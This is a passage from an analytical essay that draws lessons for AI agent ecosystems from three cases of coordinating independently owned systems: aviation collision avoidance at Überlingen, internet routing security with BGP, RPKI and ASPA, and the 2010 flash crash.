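No single organisation could write the missing rule either. The manufacturer could improve its guide but had no authority over pilots. The Boeing's operator had trained its crew to follow TCAS, and they followed it correctly, but this could not protect them from a crew that did the opposite. One country's rule would not have covered everyone involved, since the aircraft were registered in Bahrain and Russia, the controller was in Switzerland and the collision happened over Germany. In the BFU's view, TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere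 comply with it.

A common rule could have given priority to the controller instead. The argument for TCAS is that it recalculates the danger every second and coordinates with the other aircraft. Zurich's radar picture was renewed only about every 12 seconds, and when the controller told the Tupolev that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, that aircraft had already started to descend. TCAS also issues an advisory only when normal separation has broken down. BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle make the final decision, but argued that the pilot has no better basis for it than the advisory. A few other onboard alarms, such as the warning of terrain ahead, still rank above TCAS.

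BFU also recommended that TCAS send its advisories to controllers automatically. This would help controllers avoid repeating a bad instruction, but would not replace the priority rule, because the first bad instruction can come before the advisory. At Überlingen, the controller began the first instruction to descend seven seconds before TCAS issued any advisory.

### Who is responsible for which part

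National regulators certify or license manufacturers, airlines and air traffic providers and check their work, but nobody certifies that aviation as a whole is safe. Manufacturers show that their equipment meets a common standard, airlines train crews and write their manuals, and air traffic providers answer for their staff and control centres. ICAO sets the standards that must match across borders. After an accident, investigators such as BFU examine how the parts worked together. BFU sent each of its recommendations on Überlingen to the body that could act on it: ICAO for the priority rule, the Swiss regulator for staffing in Zurich, the Russian regulator for simulator training and the US regulator for the wording of the manufacturer's guide.

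This division can leave gaps when one organisation changes something that another depends on, as happened during Zurich's maintenance that night. Technicians had switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup line was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, received an alarm about the two aircraft more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through. Zurich's manual required it to tell its neighbours that the lines were down, but did not assign the task to anyone. The Swiss provider, Skyguide, later accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

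European Union law now covers changes of this kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) regulates organisations that provide air traffic control and supporting services such as navigation and weather information. It applies whenever a provider plans to change its functional system, meaning the people, procedures and equipment it uses to deliver its service.

The provider's first duty is to inform others. According to *Notification* (2019), a set of workshop slides from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, the provider must notify its regulator and supply any further information the regulator needs to decide whether to review the safety argument. It must also inform other service providers and, "where feasible", the affected aviation undertakings, which include airlines.

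The provider and the other affected providers must then work out together how they depend on one another and which assumptions and risk mitigations concern more than one of them. Each may use only the agreed versions of these assumptions and mitigations in its own safety argument. If such a rule had covered Zurich's work in 2002, Zurich and Karlsruhe would have had to discuss whether Karlsruhe was relying on the telephone, and agree on a substitute while it was off. The provider cannot put the change into service until it has completed its approved procedure for managing changes. If the regulator has selected the change for review, it must also approve the safety argument.

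Each provider argues that its own service stays safe, based on assumptions its neighbours have accepted. This does not produce a safety case for European aviation as a whole. The method resembles the contracts between components that engineers have proposed for farm machinery. For changes that involve several providers, the draft guidance in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Commission Regulation (EU) XXXX/XXX*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes an overarching safety argument that joins the separate ones. The guidance also has an entry on lack of coordination, so its drafters evidently expected that providers would sometimes fail to agree.

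The rule has two weak points. First, airlines take part only where this is feasible, although at Überlingen an airline crew had to choose between conflicting instructions. A busy control centre may serve hundreds of airlines and cannot negotiate with each, but limiting their participation leaves their assumptions partly unexamined. Second, the regulator does not examine every change. Under the European Commission's rules, it approves each provider's change procedures and then decides which notified changes to review. EASA (2014) acknowledged that this choice and the handling of changes with several participants were among the most contentious subjects of the public consultation.

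### What agent ecosystems lack

Joint assessment works in aviation partly because everyone involved needs a licence or certificate that a regulator can withdraw, so a provider that ignores its neighbours risks losing its business. Most people who run AI agents need no licence, and a firm whose customer service receives a message from a stranger's agent has no regulator to complain to about how that agent was tested.

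The number of participants also matters. Zurich could list the neighbouring control centres and knew whom to call in each. A supplier and a manufacturer whose agents trade under a contract also know whom to contact. On the open internet, an agent's owner cannot list everyone who depends on the agent, and so does not know whom to consult before making a change.

Aviation also records events and requires people to report them. BFU could reconstruct the collision second by second from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar data. The Boeing's TCAS computer was destroyed, but the Tupolev's had stored data from both aircraft. Owners of ordinary AI agents seldom have a comparable duty to keep records, and no common investigator has the right to combine the records of several owners.

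Finally, aviation changes slowly enough for neighbours to negotiate. Every crew can learn a rule about TCAS because the advisories mean the same thing from one year to the next. But a company may change its AI model without notice, so an agreement about how an agent behaves can be out of date before the other side knows about the change.

A protocol for agents could still include priority rules for conflicting instructions. For example, a marketplace operator's order to stop could override an order to buy from the agent's owner. Such a rule would need the same near-universal compliance as the one for TCAS. It would also be harder to write, because TCAS only has to choose between up and down for aircraft on a collision course, while agents can conflict in ways that nobody has listed.

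## Internet routing: independent networks held together by a protocol

Internet routing has even less central authority than aviation, because the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's protocols, cannot make any network use them. Tens of thousands of networks still exchange routes through one protocol, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and most of the traffic they pass to one another arrives. Researchers have worked out fairly exactly what such a protocol can guarantee when every network sets its own policy, and operators have been repairing the gaps for years.

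### How networks learn routes

An autonomous system is a network under a single administration, such as a university campus, a company or a large Internet provider, and it has its own number. Its routers have a detailed map of their own network but little information about others, so neighbouring networks send each other announcements. Each announcement contains a block of addresses and a list of the networks that traffic would cross to reach those addresses, as Gao and Rexford explain in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (2001).

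Suppose a university announces its block to its provider. The provider's routers decide whether to use the route and, if they do, whether to pass it on. Each network that passes the route on first adds its own number to the path. A router that finds its own network's number already in a path discards the announcement, which prevents traffic from looping. When a network can no longer reach the block, it withdraws the route, and the networks that were using that route have to choose another.

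A network can choose a longer path over a shorter one. Its operator gives each route a local preference, and routers compare path lengths only when the preferences are equal. Operators also decide which routes to announce to which neighbour. Announcing a route is an offer to carry traffic over it, so an operator can decline traffic by not announcing the route. The announcements do not reveal these policies, and many operators would not want to publish them.

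The size of the block matters more than any of these preferences. Operators write a block with a slash and the number of leading bits, out of 32, that all its addresses share. A higher number means a smaller block, so a /24 has 256 addresses and a /22 has 1,024. If a router has routes to two blocks that both contain a packet's destination, it uses the route to the smaller block, however long the path. This lets a network route traffic for part of its address space differently from the rest, but it also lets a false announcement for a small block override a true one for the larger block around it.

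Each router builds its own picture of the Internet from its neighbours' messages. Maier noted that traffic can get through even when these pictures are incomplete or disagree. He thought the Internet could be developed collaboratively largely because it also operates collaboratively. But he warned that this kind of control depends on "good intentions", so participants that misbehave, by accident or on purpose, can do a lot of damage.

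### Three reasonable policies with no stable outcome

Routing can fail even if every operator is honest. In one example, three networks each have a direct link to a destination, network 0. The three are also linked in a ring, and each operator prefers the path through the next network in the ring, perhaps because its direct link is congested.

| Network | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
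| 1 | Through 3 to 0 | Directly to 0 |
| 2 | Through 1 to 0 | Directly to 0 |
| 3 | Through 2 to 0 | Directly to 0 |

The operators have filtered out all other paths. Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan (2005), in *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence*, take this example from earlier research. A set of choices is stable if no network has an available path that it prefers to its current one, and no set of choices is stable in this example.

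Network 1 can go through 3 only while 3 uses its direct path, since otherwise the path 1 prefers does not exist. In a stable state, then, 1 goes through 3 exactly when 3 goes direct. Likewise, 2 goes through 1 exactly when 1 goes direct, and 3 goes through 2 exactly when 2 goes direct. If 1 goes direct, 2 goes through 1, so 3 goes direct, and 1 would then switch to the path through 3. If 1 goes through 3, 2 goes direct, so 3 goes through 2, and the path 1 was using no longer exists. Both cases are contradictory, so no stable state exists.

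In practice, the routers would keep switching. Suppose 1 and 3 go direct and 2 goes through 1. Since 3 has a direct path, 1 switches to the path through 3. This breaks 2's path, so 2 goes direct. Now 3 switches to the path through 2, which breaks 1's path, so 1 goes direct again. Then 2 goes back through 1, and 3 has to go direct. After these six changes, the networks are back on their original routes.

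When only two networks are involved and each prefers the path through the other to its own direct path, there are two stable outcomes. In each, one network uses its direct path and the other routes through it. Timing determines which outcome they reach, and if they always react at the same moment, they can keep switching paths forever without reaching either.

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, developed the general theory. They call a circular set of conflicting preferences a dispute wheel. They proved that if the policies contain no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable outcome and the routers always reach it. Some systems with a dispute wheel also settle. They also showed that a single broken link can leave a system with no stable outcome, even if its policies have worked for years.

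Checking for this in advance would be hard, even for someone who knew every network's policy. Deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in all cases as the number of networks grows. The Internet has no integrator with the right to read every policy, and such an integrator might still not get an answer. However, Griffin and colleagues did not know whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability that people had observed on the real Internet.

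### Business rules that make routing settle

Gao and Rexford suspected that ordinary commercial practice explained why routing had not broken down in this way. Most links between networks follow one of two kinds of contract. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the Internet, while two peers, usually of similar size, exchange traffic between their own customers free of charge. Gao and Rexford set three conditions based on these contracts:

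- Announcing: a network announces all its routes to its customers, but announces only its own blocks and its customers' blocks to its providers and peers. Otherwise it would carry traffic between two providers and pay both of them.
- Choosing: a network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider. Among its customer routes, or among the others, it can choose as it likes.
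- Hierarchy: no network is its own provider, even indirectly. If A buys access from B and B buys from C, then C does not buy from A.

If every network meets these conditions, routing settles from any starting point and for any order in which routers process their messages, even after a link or network fails. No operator has to reveal its policy, and nobody has to coordinate the operators.

The proof goes through the hierarchy twice. The first pass starts at the destination's own network and works up from customers to providers. Each network that has a customer route chooses its best one. This choice is final because its customers have already made theirs and it will not prefer a route from a peer or provider. The second pass works down from providers to customers and covers the networks that found no customer route. Their choices are also final, because their providers have already chosen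 and their peers announce only customer routes, which were fixed in the first pass. Real routers don't act in this order, but Gao and Rexford show that any order leads to the same result as long as every router keeps processing updates.

The conditions rule out the three-network example. If network 0 is a customer of the other three, each of them can prefer the path through its neighbour only if that neighbour is also its customer. That would make 3 a customer of 1, 1 a customer of 2, and 2 a customer of 3, which breaks the hierarchy. If network 0 is their provider or peer, 3 can announce to 1 its direct route to 0 only if 1 is its customer, and the same reasoning produces a circle of customers in the other direction. Gao and Rexford give a version in which only one network breaks the choosing rule, and the three may still never settle.

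The guarantee depends on several assumptions. One is that every network follows the rules. Operators have a financial reason to follow the rule for choosing routes, because they don't pay their customers to carry traffic. Another is that each pair of networks has a single, clear relationship, which is not always true. Feamster and colleagues describe a case from 2001 in which the provider PSINet stopped peering with AboveNet, another provider. To reach PSINet's customers again, AboveNet bought access only to them from a third provider, Verio. The conditions would then have required Verio to prefer AboveNet's route for traffic to AboveNet over any other, even though Verio had sold AboveNet only this limited service.

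The hierarchy is the condition an operator is least able to check, because a circle of providers may include networks it has never dealt with. Gao and Rexford proposed a public registry that would list only who provides access to whom. Software could quickly search it for circles without seeing anyone's policies. Feamster and colleagues considered networks with complete freedom both to rank routes and to choose which ones to announce. They proved that stability could then essentially be guaranteed only if networks ranked paths by length, which would mean giving up most of the freedom BGP was designed to allow.

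Finally, the model assumes that each address block originates only from the network that holds it. The theorem shows that routing will settle, but not that traffic will reach the right place.

### How Pakistan Telecom diverted YouTube's traffic

On Sunday 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom announced addresses that belonged to YouTube. According to *YouTube Hijacked* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008), Pakistan's government had decided to block the site because of a video, and the company apparently set its own routers to discard traffic for 208.65.153.0/24. Discarding the traffic affected only users in Pakistan and was not an unusual way to block a site. That address range contained all of YouTube's web servers and the servers that translate its name into addresses. YouTube announced only the larger range around it, 208.65.152.0/22, so any router that received a route to the smaller range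 would prefer it.

The route then leaked out of Pakistan. *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, the Internet address registry for Europe and the Middle East, describes the sequence of events.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces 208.65.153.0/24, and its provider PCCW Global passes the route on | The route reaches its widest spread within two minutes, and YouTube's traffic goes to Pakistan |
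| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | The blocks are now the same size, so policies and path lengths decide, and some traffic still goes to Pakistan |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two halves, 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25 | Every router that receives these routes sends its traffic to YouTube |
| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom's number appears an extra time in the path of its route | The longer path makes more routers choose YouTube |
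| 21:01 | PCCW Global withdraws Pakistan Telecom's routes | The diversion ends |

YouTube took about 80 minutes to react, and its strongest countermeasure, announcing /25 address blocks, reached only part of the Internet. When RIPE NCC checked afterwards, 105 of the networks that send it data had the /24, but only 21 had a /25, since many operators ignore blocks that small. RIPE NCC's records track which routes spread, so they don't measure how many users lost access.

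Accounts of how the incident ended differ slightly. According to the log in CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*, the withdrawal came at 20:59:39 and PCCW disconnected Pakistan Telecom. RIPE NCC found that the disconnection was incomplete, because routes from other Pakistani networks still reached the Internet through Pakistan Telecom and PCCW.

YouTube could only announce competing routes, but PCCW could stop the false one, and did so more than two hours later. As CircleID points out, PCCW could have prevented the diversion by checking whether Pakistan Telecom was entitled to announce the address block. RIPE NCC already ran a route registry to help operators set up such checks, but the protocol did not require PCCW to make them. The sanction Maier identified, refusal to carry traffic, worked here because Pakistan Telecom depended on a provider that was willing to act.

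### Checking who may announce a block

The most widely used fix lets operators check where a route starts. The holder of an address block signs a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a record of which network may announce the block and the smallest part of it that the network may announce separately. The certificates behind the signatures form the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). Other operators download the records, check the signatures on a separate machine and load the results into their routers. A route is valid if it matches a record, invalid if records exist for the block but none matches, and "not found" if nobody has signed a record for the block. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, a blog post by the network-monitoring company Kentik, describes route origin validation as two steps, in which holders publish records and networks then reject invalid routes.

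If YouTube had signed a record for its /22 and PCCW had rejected invalid routes in 2008, PCCW would not have passed on Pakistan Telecom's /24. But YouTube's emergency announcements would also have been invalid unless its record allowed blocks that small, so a holder has to plan for emergencies when it signs a record. Mistakes in records can also cause outages. Kentik reports that North Korea, which has only four /24 blocks, caused a national outage by misconfiguring a record while introducing the system.

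Publishing these records has become normal. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that 60.3 per cent of routes worldwide were valid, 37.7 per cent not found and 2.0 per cent invalid. The valid share had risen about six percentage points since February 2025. The busiest destinations published records earlier than the rest. A January 2025 post to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, cites a Kentik estimate that about 74 per cent of traffic was going to destinations with records. By 26 July 2026 the carrier Hurricane Electric counted records for 67.16 per cent of address blocks, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*.

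It is harder to measure how many networks reject invalid routes. Kentik found that these routes rarely spread to more than a third of the Internet, because many major networks drop them. Ipregistry reports, at third hand, that 12.3 per cent of networks had full protection and 36.2 per cent did not validate routes at all. These results are compatible, because a large carrier that drops an invalid route also protects many smaller networks that connect through it, though not on every path.

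### Checking the path

Origin validation checks only the network at the start of the path, so an attacker can put the rightful network's number at the start of an invented path and the route will pass as valid. Validation also misses route leaks, in which a network passes a genuine route to a neighbour that shouldn't have received it. For example, a small company with two providers may announce one provider's routes to the other by mistake and end up carrying traffic between them.

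In 2017 the IETF published BGPsec, a remedy for forged paths. When a network passes a route on, it signs the path and the number of the network that receives it, so nobody can later add or remove a number without invalidating a signature. BGPsec does not stop leaks, because a network can correctly sign a route that it should have kept to itself. It also requires routers to do cryptographic work, its protection ends at the first network that doesn't take part, and hardly any operators use it.

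A newer scheme, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), requires less. Each network signs a list of its providers. *ASPA* (Bruijnzeels, 2026), a set of slides from RIPE NCC, explains how routers use these lists. For any two neighbouring networks on a path, the first may have listed the second as a provider, published a list without it, or published no list.

If every network follows Gao and Rexford's announcing rule, each route climbs from customers to providers, may cross one link between peers at the top, and then descends from providers to customers. A route that descends and then climbs again has a valley, and the network at the bottom has leaked it. To find valleys, the router traces the longest climb the lists allow from the origin and the longest descent they allow to its own end of the path. It accepts the path if the two overlap, share a network at the top or are one link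 apart, and rejects it if the gap is larger. ASPA therefore lets routers check part of what Gao and Rexford had to assume. As with origin validation, a separate machine does the cryptography.

The check depends on operators describing their own contracts accurately. At a RIPE meeting, ASPA classed a genuine route received by the participants' network as invalid. Two networks on the path considered a third to be their peer and had left it off their provider lists, although in practice it carried their traffic as a provider. One of them solved the problem by adding the third network to its list. Bruijnzeels thinks ASPA worked correctly, since both networks had declared through their lists that the third was not a provider. But the case shows that some networks do not have the single, clear relationship that the theorem requires.

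ASPA is at a much earlier stage than origin validation. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 87 networks with a published list at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later, about 0.5 per cent of all networks. In November 2025, RIPE NCC added ASPA to the web page where its members manage their records, and by May 2026 its region had more than 1,000 lists (Bruijnzeels, 2026, *Six Months of ASPA*). Ipregistry cites a Hurricane Electric figure of 2.54 per cent of networks for July 2026, which may not be comparable with APNIC's. *NRO RPKI Program 2025 in review*, from the African registry AFRINIC, reports that all the regional registries have committed to supporting ASPA by the end of 2026.

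Routers have been slower to support it. In June 2026 Bruijnzeels listed three programs that could check the lists, while Cisco was still testing its version. The IETF had not finished the standard, though APNIC thought it might appear in late 2026. The working group responsible now publishes a standard only after several independent implementations work together, so it rarely has to persuade operators to adopt a standard that nobody has implemented.

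### Why early adopters gain little

Publishing a ROA takes little effort, but it protects the holder only if other networks reject invalid routes. Rejecting invalid routes protects a network's own users, but only for destinations whose holders have published ROAs. Each step is therefore worth less to the networks that go first. Origin validation overcame this problem partly because it does not need every network on a path to take part. If a bank publishes a ROA and a large carrier checks routes against it, the carrier's customers are protected even if no other network on the path uses RPKI.

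ASPA also works when some networks have not published lists, but too many lists are still missing. Bruijnzeels examined 700,000 different paths that led to large networks with no providers of their own. On 93.7 per cent of them, no other network had published a list. Routers could confirm only 0.2 per cent as valid and reject 0.5 per cent as invalid, and the lists were too incomplete to settle another 5.5 per cent. A company that bought new routers to check these paths would learn nothing about more than nine in ten of them. A company that publishes a list gains little while so few networks check it. If it later changes provider and forgets to update the list, networks that do check may reject its routes, so Bruijnzeels advises operators not to sign a list they will not maintain.

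The largest networks can do the most to break this deadlock. They have no providers, and when they declare this in a signed record, other routers can recognise many more leaks. If they also reject invalid paths, they keep leaks from spreading. BGPsec has the worst incentives for adoption because a network gets full protection for a route only when every network on the path takes part.

Maier noted that joining the Internet is worthwhile for each network because connecting is cheap and gives access to everyone else. Networks have less incentive to invest in security because much of the benefit goes to other networks. Maier also found that the Internet is poor at excluding members that deliberately refuse to cooperate.

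Operators have tried to make up for this with voluntary norms. Members of Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), which began in 2014, agree to filter false announcements from their customers, block traffic with forged source addresses, keep their contact details up to date, and publish data that lets others check their routes. PCCW failed to filter a customer's false announcement in 2008. China Telecom joined in late 2020, after several major leaks, and Kentik notes that no major leak has involved a Chinese telecom company since. But other networks also rejected more invalid routes over the same years, so it is difficult to say how much the norms contributed.

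Governments have also applied some pressure. In 2024 the US communications regulator proposed that large broadband providers prepare plans for routing security and report on their progress, and the White House urged federal agencies to publish records for their own addresses. In China, a single national body, the Internet registry, raised coverage from 4 to 81 per cent of routes between April and July 2026 by publishing records for the country's main carriers. One record for China Mobile grew from 69 entries to 19,975. Kentik does not explain why the registry acted. South Korea still has almost no coverage.

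### How much carries over to AI agents

Routing is an encouraging precedent because it shows that owners who keep their policies secret can still produce a stable whole. The proof was possible because BGP messages have a fixed, narrow meaning. A router can accept a route, rank it, pass it on or ignore it, and an operator can write down how it ranks its options. AI agents mostly exchange free text, which the receiver has to interpret and which may lead it to do something neither owner listed in advance. The protocols that connect agents fix the format of the messages but not the meaning of this text. Without a list of possible choices, nobody can state a rule like "prefer customer routes" or prove what follows from it.

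The same circular conflict could arise among AI agents. Three purchasing agents could each prefer a deal that is available only while the next agent has not taken its own preferred deal, and they could then cancel and rebook indefinitely. Their owners would be less likely than network operators to discover this in advance, because an agent's preferences may depend on its instructions, its model and the conversation so far. Designers could still look for a theorem like Gao and Rexford's for limited exchanges, such as bids in a fixed format.

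Even then, the rule would have to suit the agents' owners. The rule for choosing routes has lasted because it is profitable to follow. A rule that cost an agent's owner money would need a sanction. The nearest equivalent to a carrier refusing traffic would be a marketplace or hosting company refusing to serve the agent.

Signed records of origin are perhaps the easiest part to copy. A company could publish a signed list of the agents that act for it, and anyone who received a message could check the sender against that list without help from the services in between. This would prove whose agent sent the message but not that the agent was behaving properly, just as a route with a valid origin can still be a leak.

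Network operators, like neighbouring control centres, also know whom to contact. Pakistan Telecom reached the rest of the Internet through a provider that could cut off its routes, and the path in each announcement identified that provider to everyone else. An agent that receives a harmful message from a stranger on the open Internet may have no such path to trace or provider to contact.

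## The 2010 flash crash: trading programs with different owners

On a financial exchange, each firm writes its own trading program and keeps its strategy secret. The exchange matches their orders under published rules without telling either side who the other is. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, without any news that could explain it. The staffs of the two agencies that regulate the markets involved, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares, took nearly five months to publish a joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

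### Half an hour on 6 May

The crash began in the market for futures on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The most popular contract, the E-mini, gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves, so an investor who owns many shares can sell E-minis to offset losses if the market falls. Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts. A mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, decided to protect its shares by selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion.

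According to the regulators' account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Such a rule works well when high volume means that many people want to buy, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and hold positions briefly. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program sold faster in response to this extra volume. Other firms bought futures while selling shares or funds that tracked the same index, which spread the selling to the stock market.

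| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45:28 | Broad share indices fall 5 to 6 per cent, to lows 9 to 10 per cent below their opening levels |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-minis remain, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading in the contract |
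| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and E-mini prices soon start to rise |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

The pause came from Stop Logic, a safeguard in the trading system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). It stops trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price too far. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction.

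Individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Daly reports in *The Telltale Trade* that share traders pulled back from trading when they saw share prices and futures prices diverge. Firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves began to send some of them to the exchanges, which added to the selling there. Many small investors had also placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level.

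Where no real buyers remained, these orders traded against stub quotes, placeholder offers at absurd prices that trading firms never expected anyone to accept. The consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. An Apple share sold for almost $100,000. Some exchanges also stopped relying on the prices that other exchanges published, which broke the link that normally keeps prices similar across markets. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, using criteria that many traders considered arbitrary.

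### Whether one sale could have caused it

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, rejected the emphasis on the large sale, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume of 5.7 million. In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. This agrees with the regulators' figures, in which the program had about 40,000 contracts left to sell at 2:45.

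CME Group was defending its own market, but its numbers raise a fair question. However, the percentages understate the pressure that the sale created, because they compare it with all trading, including contracts that high-frequency traders bought and resold within seconds. Each of those purchases added to the total, but someone else still had to be willing to hold the contracts.

Kirilenko and colleagues measured how much the rapid traders would hold. They had records of every completed E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the accounts on both sides, and classified more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. Some accounts bought and sold all day but kept their holdings small relative to their trading. The researchers classed the 16 busiest of these as High Frequency Traders and the others as Market Makers. They chose these accounts using only the three days before the crash, so that unusual trading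 on 6 May would not affect the selection.

| Measure | High Frequency Traders | Market Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volume, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Largest combined holding, approximately | 4,000 contracts | 1,500 contracts |

In the minutes before the crash, investors who were building up large positions for the day sold about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. The rapid traders could absorb only a small part of this excess. Most of it went to a third group, which probably included many firms that were selling shares at the same time. Prices had to fall a long way before enough buyers appeared.

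The researchers then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. The High Frequency Traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. This pattern was the same during the crash as on the previous three days, but the Market Makers' pattern changed. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further. The Market Makers held their contracts until after the pause.

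Slides titled *The Flash Crash*, apparently for an early version of this research, include a June 2010 survey in which over 80 per cent of US retail advisers mainly blamed computers and high-frequency trading for the day's volatility. The slides reject the claim that high-frequency traders caused the crash. The traders' unchanged behaviour is a limited defence, however, because the same selling into a falling market does more harm when there are few buyers. The data also covered only completed trades, so the researchers could not see which firms had withdrawn their offers to buy.

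If each of the 16 owners had tested its program on the market of 3 to 5 May, all the programs could have passed by keeping their holdings small and their losses low. The tests would still have given limited assurance, because they would not have included a large sale that sped up in response to the programs' own trading.

### The trader in London

In 2015 US authorities alleged that spoofing had contributed materially to the crash. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept. The authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, with repeatedly placing large sell orders slightly above the market price so that other traders would expect heavy selling and lower their own prices. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020. His plea did not establish how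 much his orders contributed to the crash.

In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested the allegation using trades and the orders at the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini market, timed to the millisecond. Sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the current one, which is consistent with Sarao's method. On the days they sampled, however, imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen such an effect. The regulators' original explanation, a nervous market and a badly executed large sale, was enough to account for the data.

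They could not completely rule out Sarao as a cause. His orders might have contributed to the crash if some programs tracked orders far from the current price and stopped trading when there were too many. Outside researchers don't have the programs and cannot rerun that afternoon's trading without his orders.

Aldrich and colleagues also found a possible cause that the regulators had missed. Public reports of some trades in the largest S&P 500 fund began to lag at almost the same time as the crash started, and the delay grew. Once it reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a late label, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust the prices they saw. If so, the five-second pause may have contributed less to the recovery than people usually think. But heavy trading could equally have caused the delay, and the researchers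 described this finding as preliminary.

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit", which is still the best-supported view. The sale was the most likely trigger, but it did its damage because the market was already short of buyers and trading programs responded to one another.

### A market that nobody designed

Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at Bristol, and Linda Northrop, of the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, argued in *The Global Financial Markets* (2011), a review for the UK government, that the search for a trigger was too narrow. They described the world's markets as an ultra-large-scale system of systems. The term "ultra-large-scale" comes from a study of very large software systems that the US Army had commissioned from Northrop's institute. The markets include exchanges, trading programs, settlement systems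 and the people who use them. They had grown piece by piece, without an overall design.

Cliff and Northrop gave two reasons why the behaviour of such a system is hard to predict. The parts change how they respond, because people and some programs learn from experience. The whole may also show emergent behaviour that even perfect knowledge of the parts would not reveal. They therefore called the crash a "normal failure", adapting an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly linked.

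They also thought that people in the markets had grown used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had found that the same thing happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where each flight that survived a known fault made the fault seem more acceptable. Traders had likewise seen very fast price movements for years without disaster. London's exchange had introduced automatic pauses after the 1987 crash, but US markets resisted a similar proposal until 2010.

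The crash came more than an hour before the US markets closed, so prices had time to recover. Their most alarming argument was that if it had come just before the close, traders in Tokyo would have seen a record fall with no explanation and would probably have sold, and Europe might have followed. This is conjecture, and traders in Tokyo might have suspected a fault instead. But nothing in the market's design had ensured that the crash would come early enough for prices to recover.

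Cliff and Northrop proposed that governments build national facilities for simulating financial markets, on the scale of those for weather forecasting. Regulators would run many simulated markets to estimate how likely various outcomes were and to find dangerous combinations before they occurred, rather than to predict prices. They could also test a new rule in simulation before imposing it on the real market.

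Simulating markets is only partly comparable to forecasting weather, because firms would read the results and change their programs. A simulation would also need realistic copies of programs that their owners keep secret and revise often. Cliff and Northrop themselves doubted that engineers yet had methods suited to systems of this size. A simulation that reproduced the crash could still show which rules make such feedback possible, even if it could not predict when the next crash would come.

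### Pauses and price bands

Regulators and exchanges chose controls that don't require anyone to understand the programs. In 2010 they began a trial that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. They also banned stub quotes, as CME Group had urged.

Price bands began replacing the trial in 2013. The system averages each share's price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far above or below that average. For most large companies, the band is 5 per cent each way during the main part of the day. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A band would have stopped Accenture from trading at one cent, whichever program sent the order.

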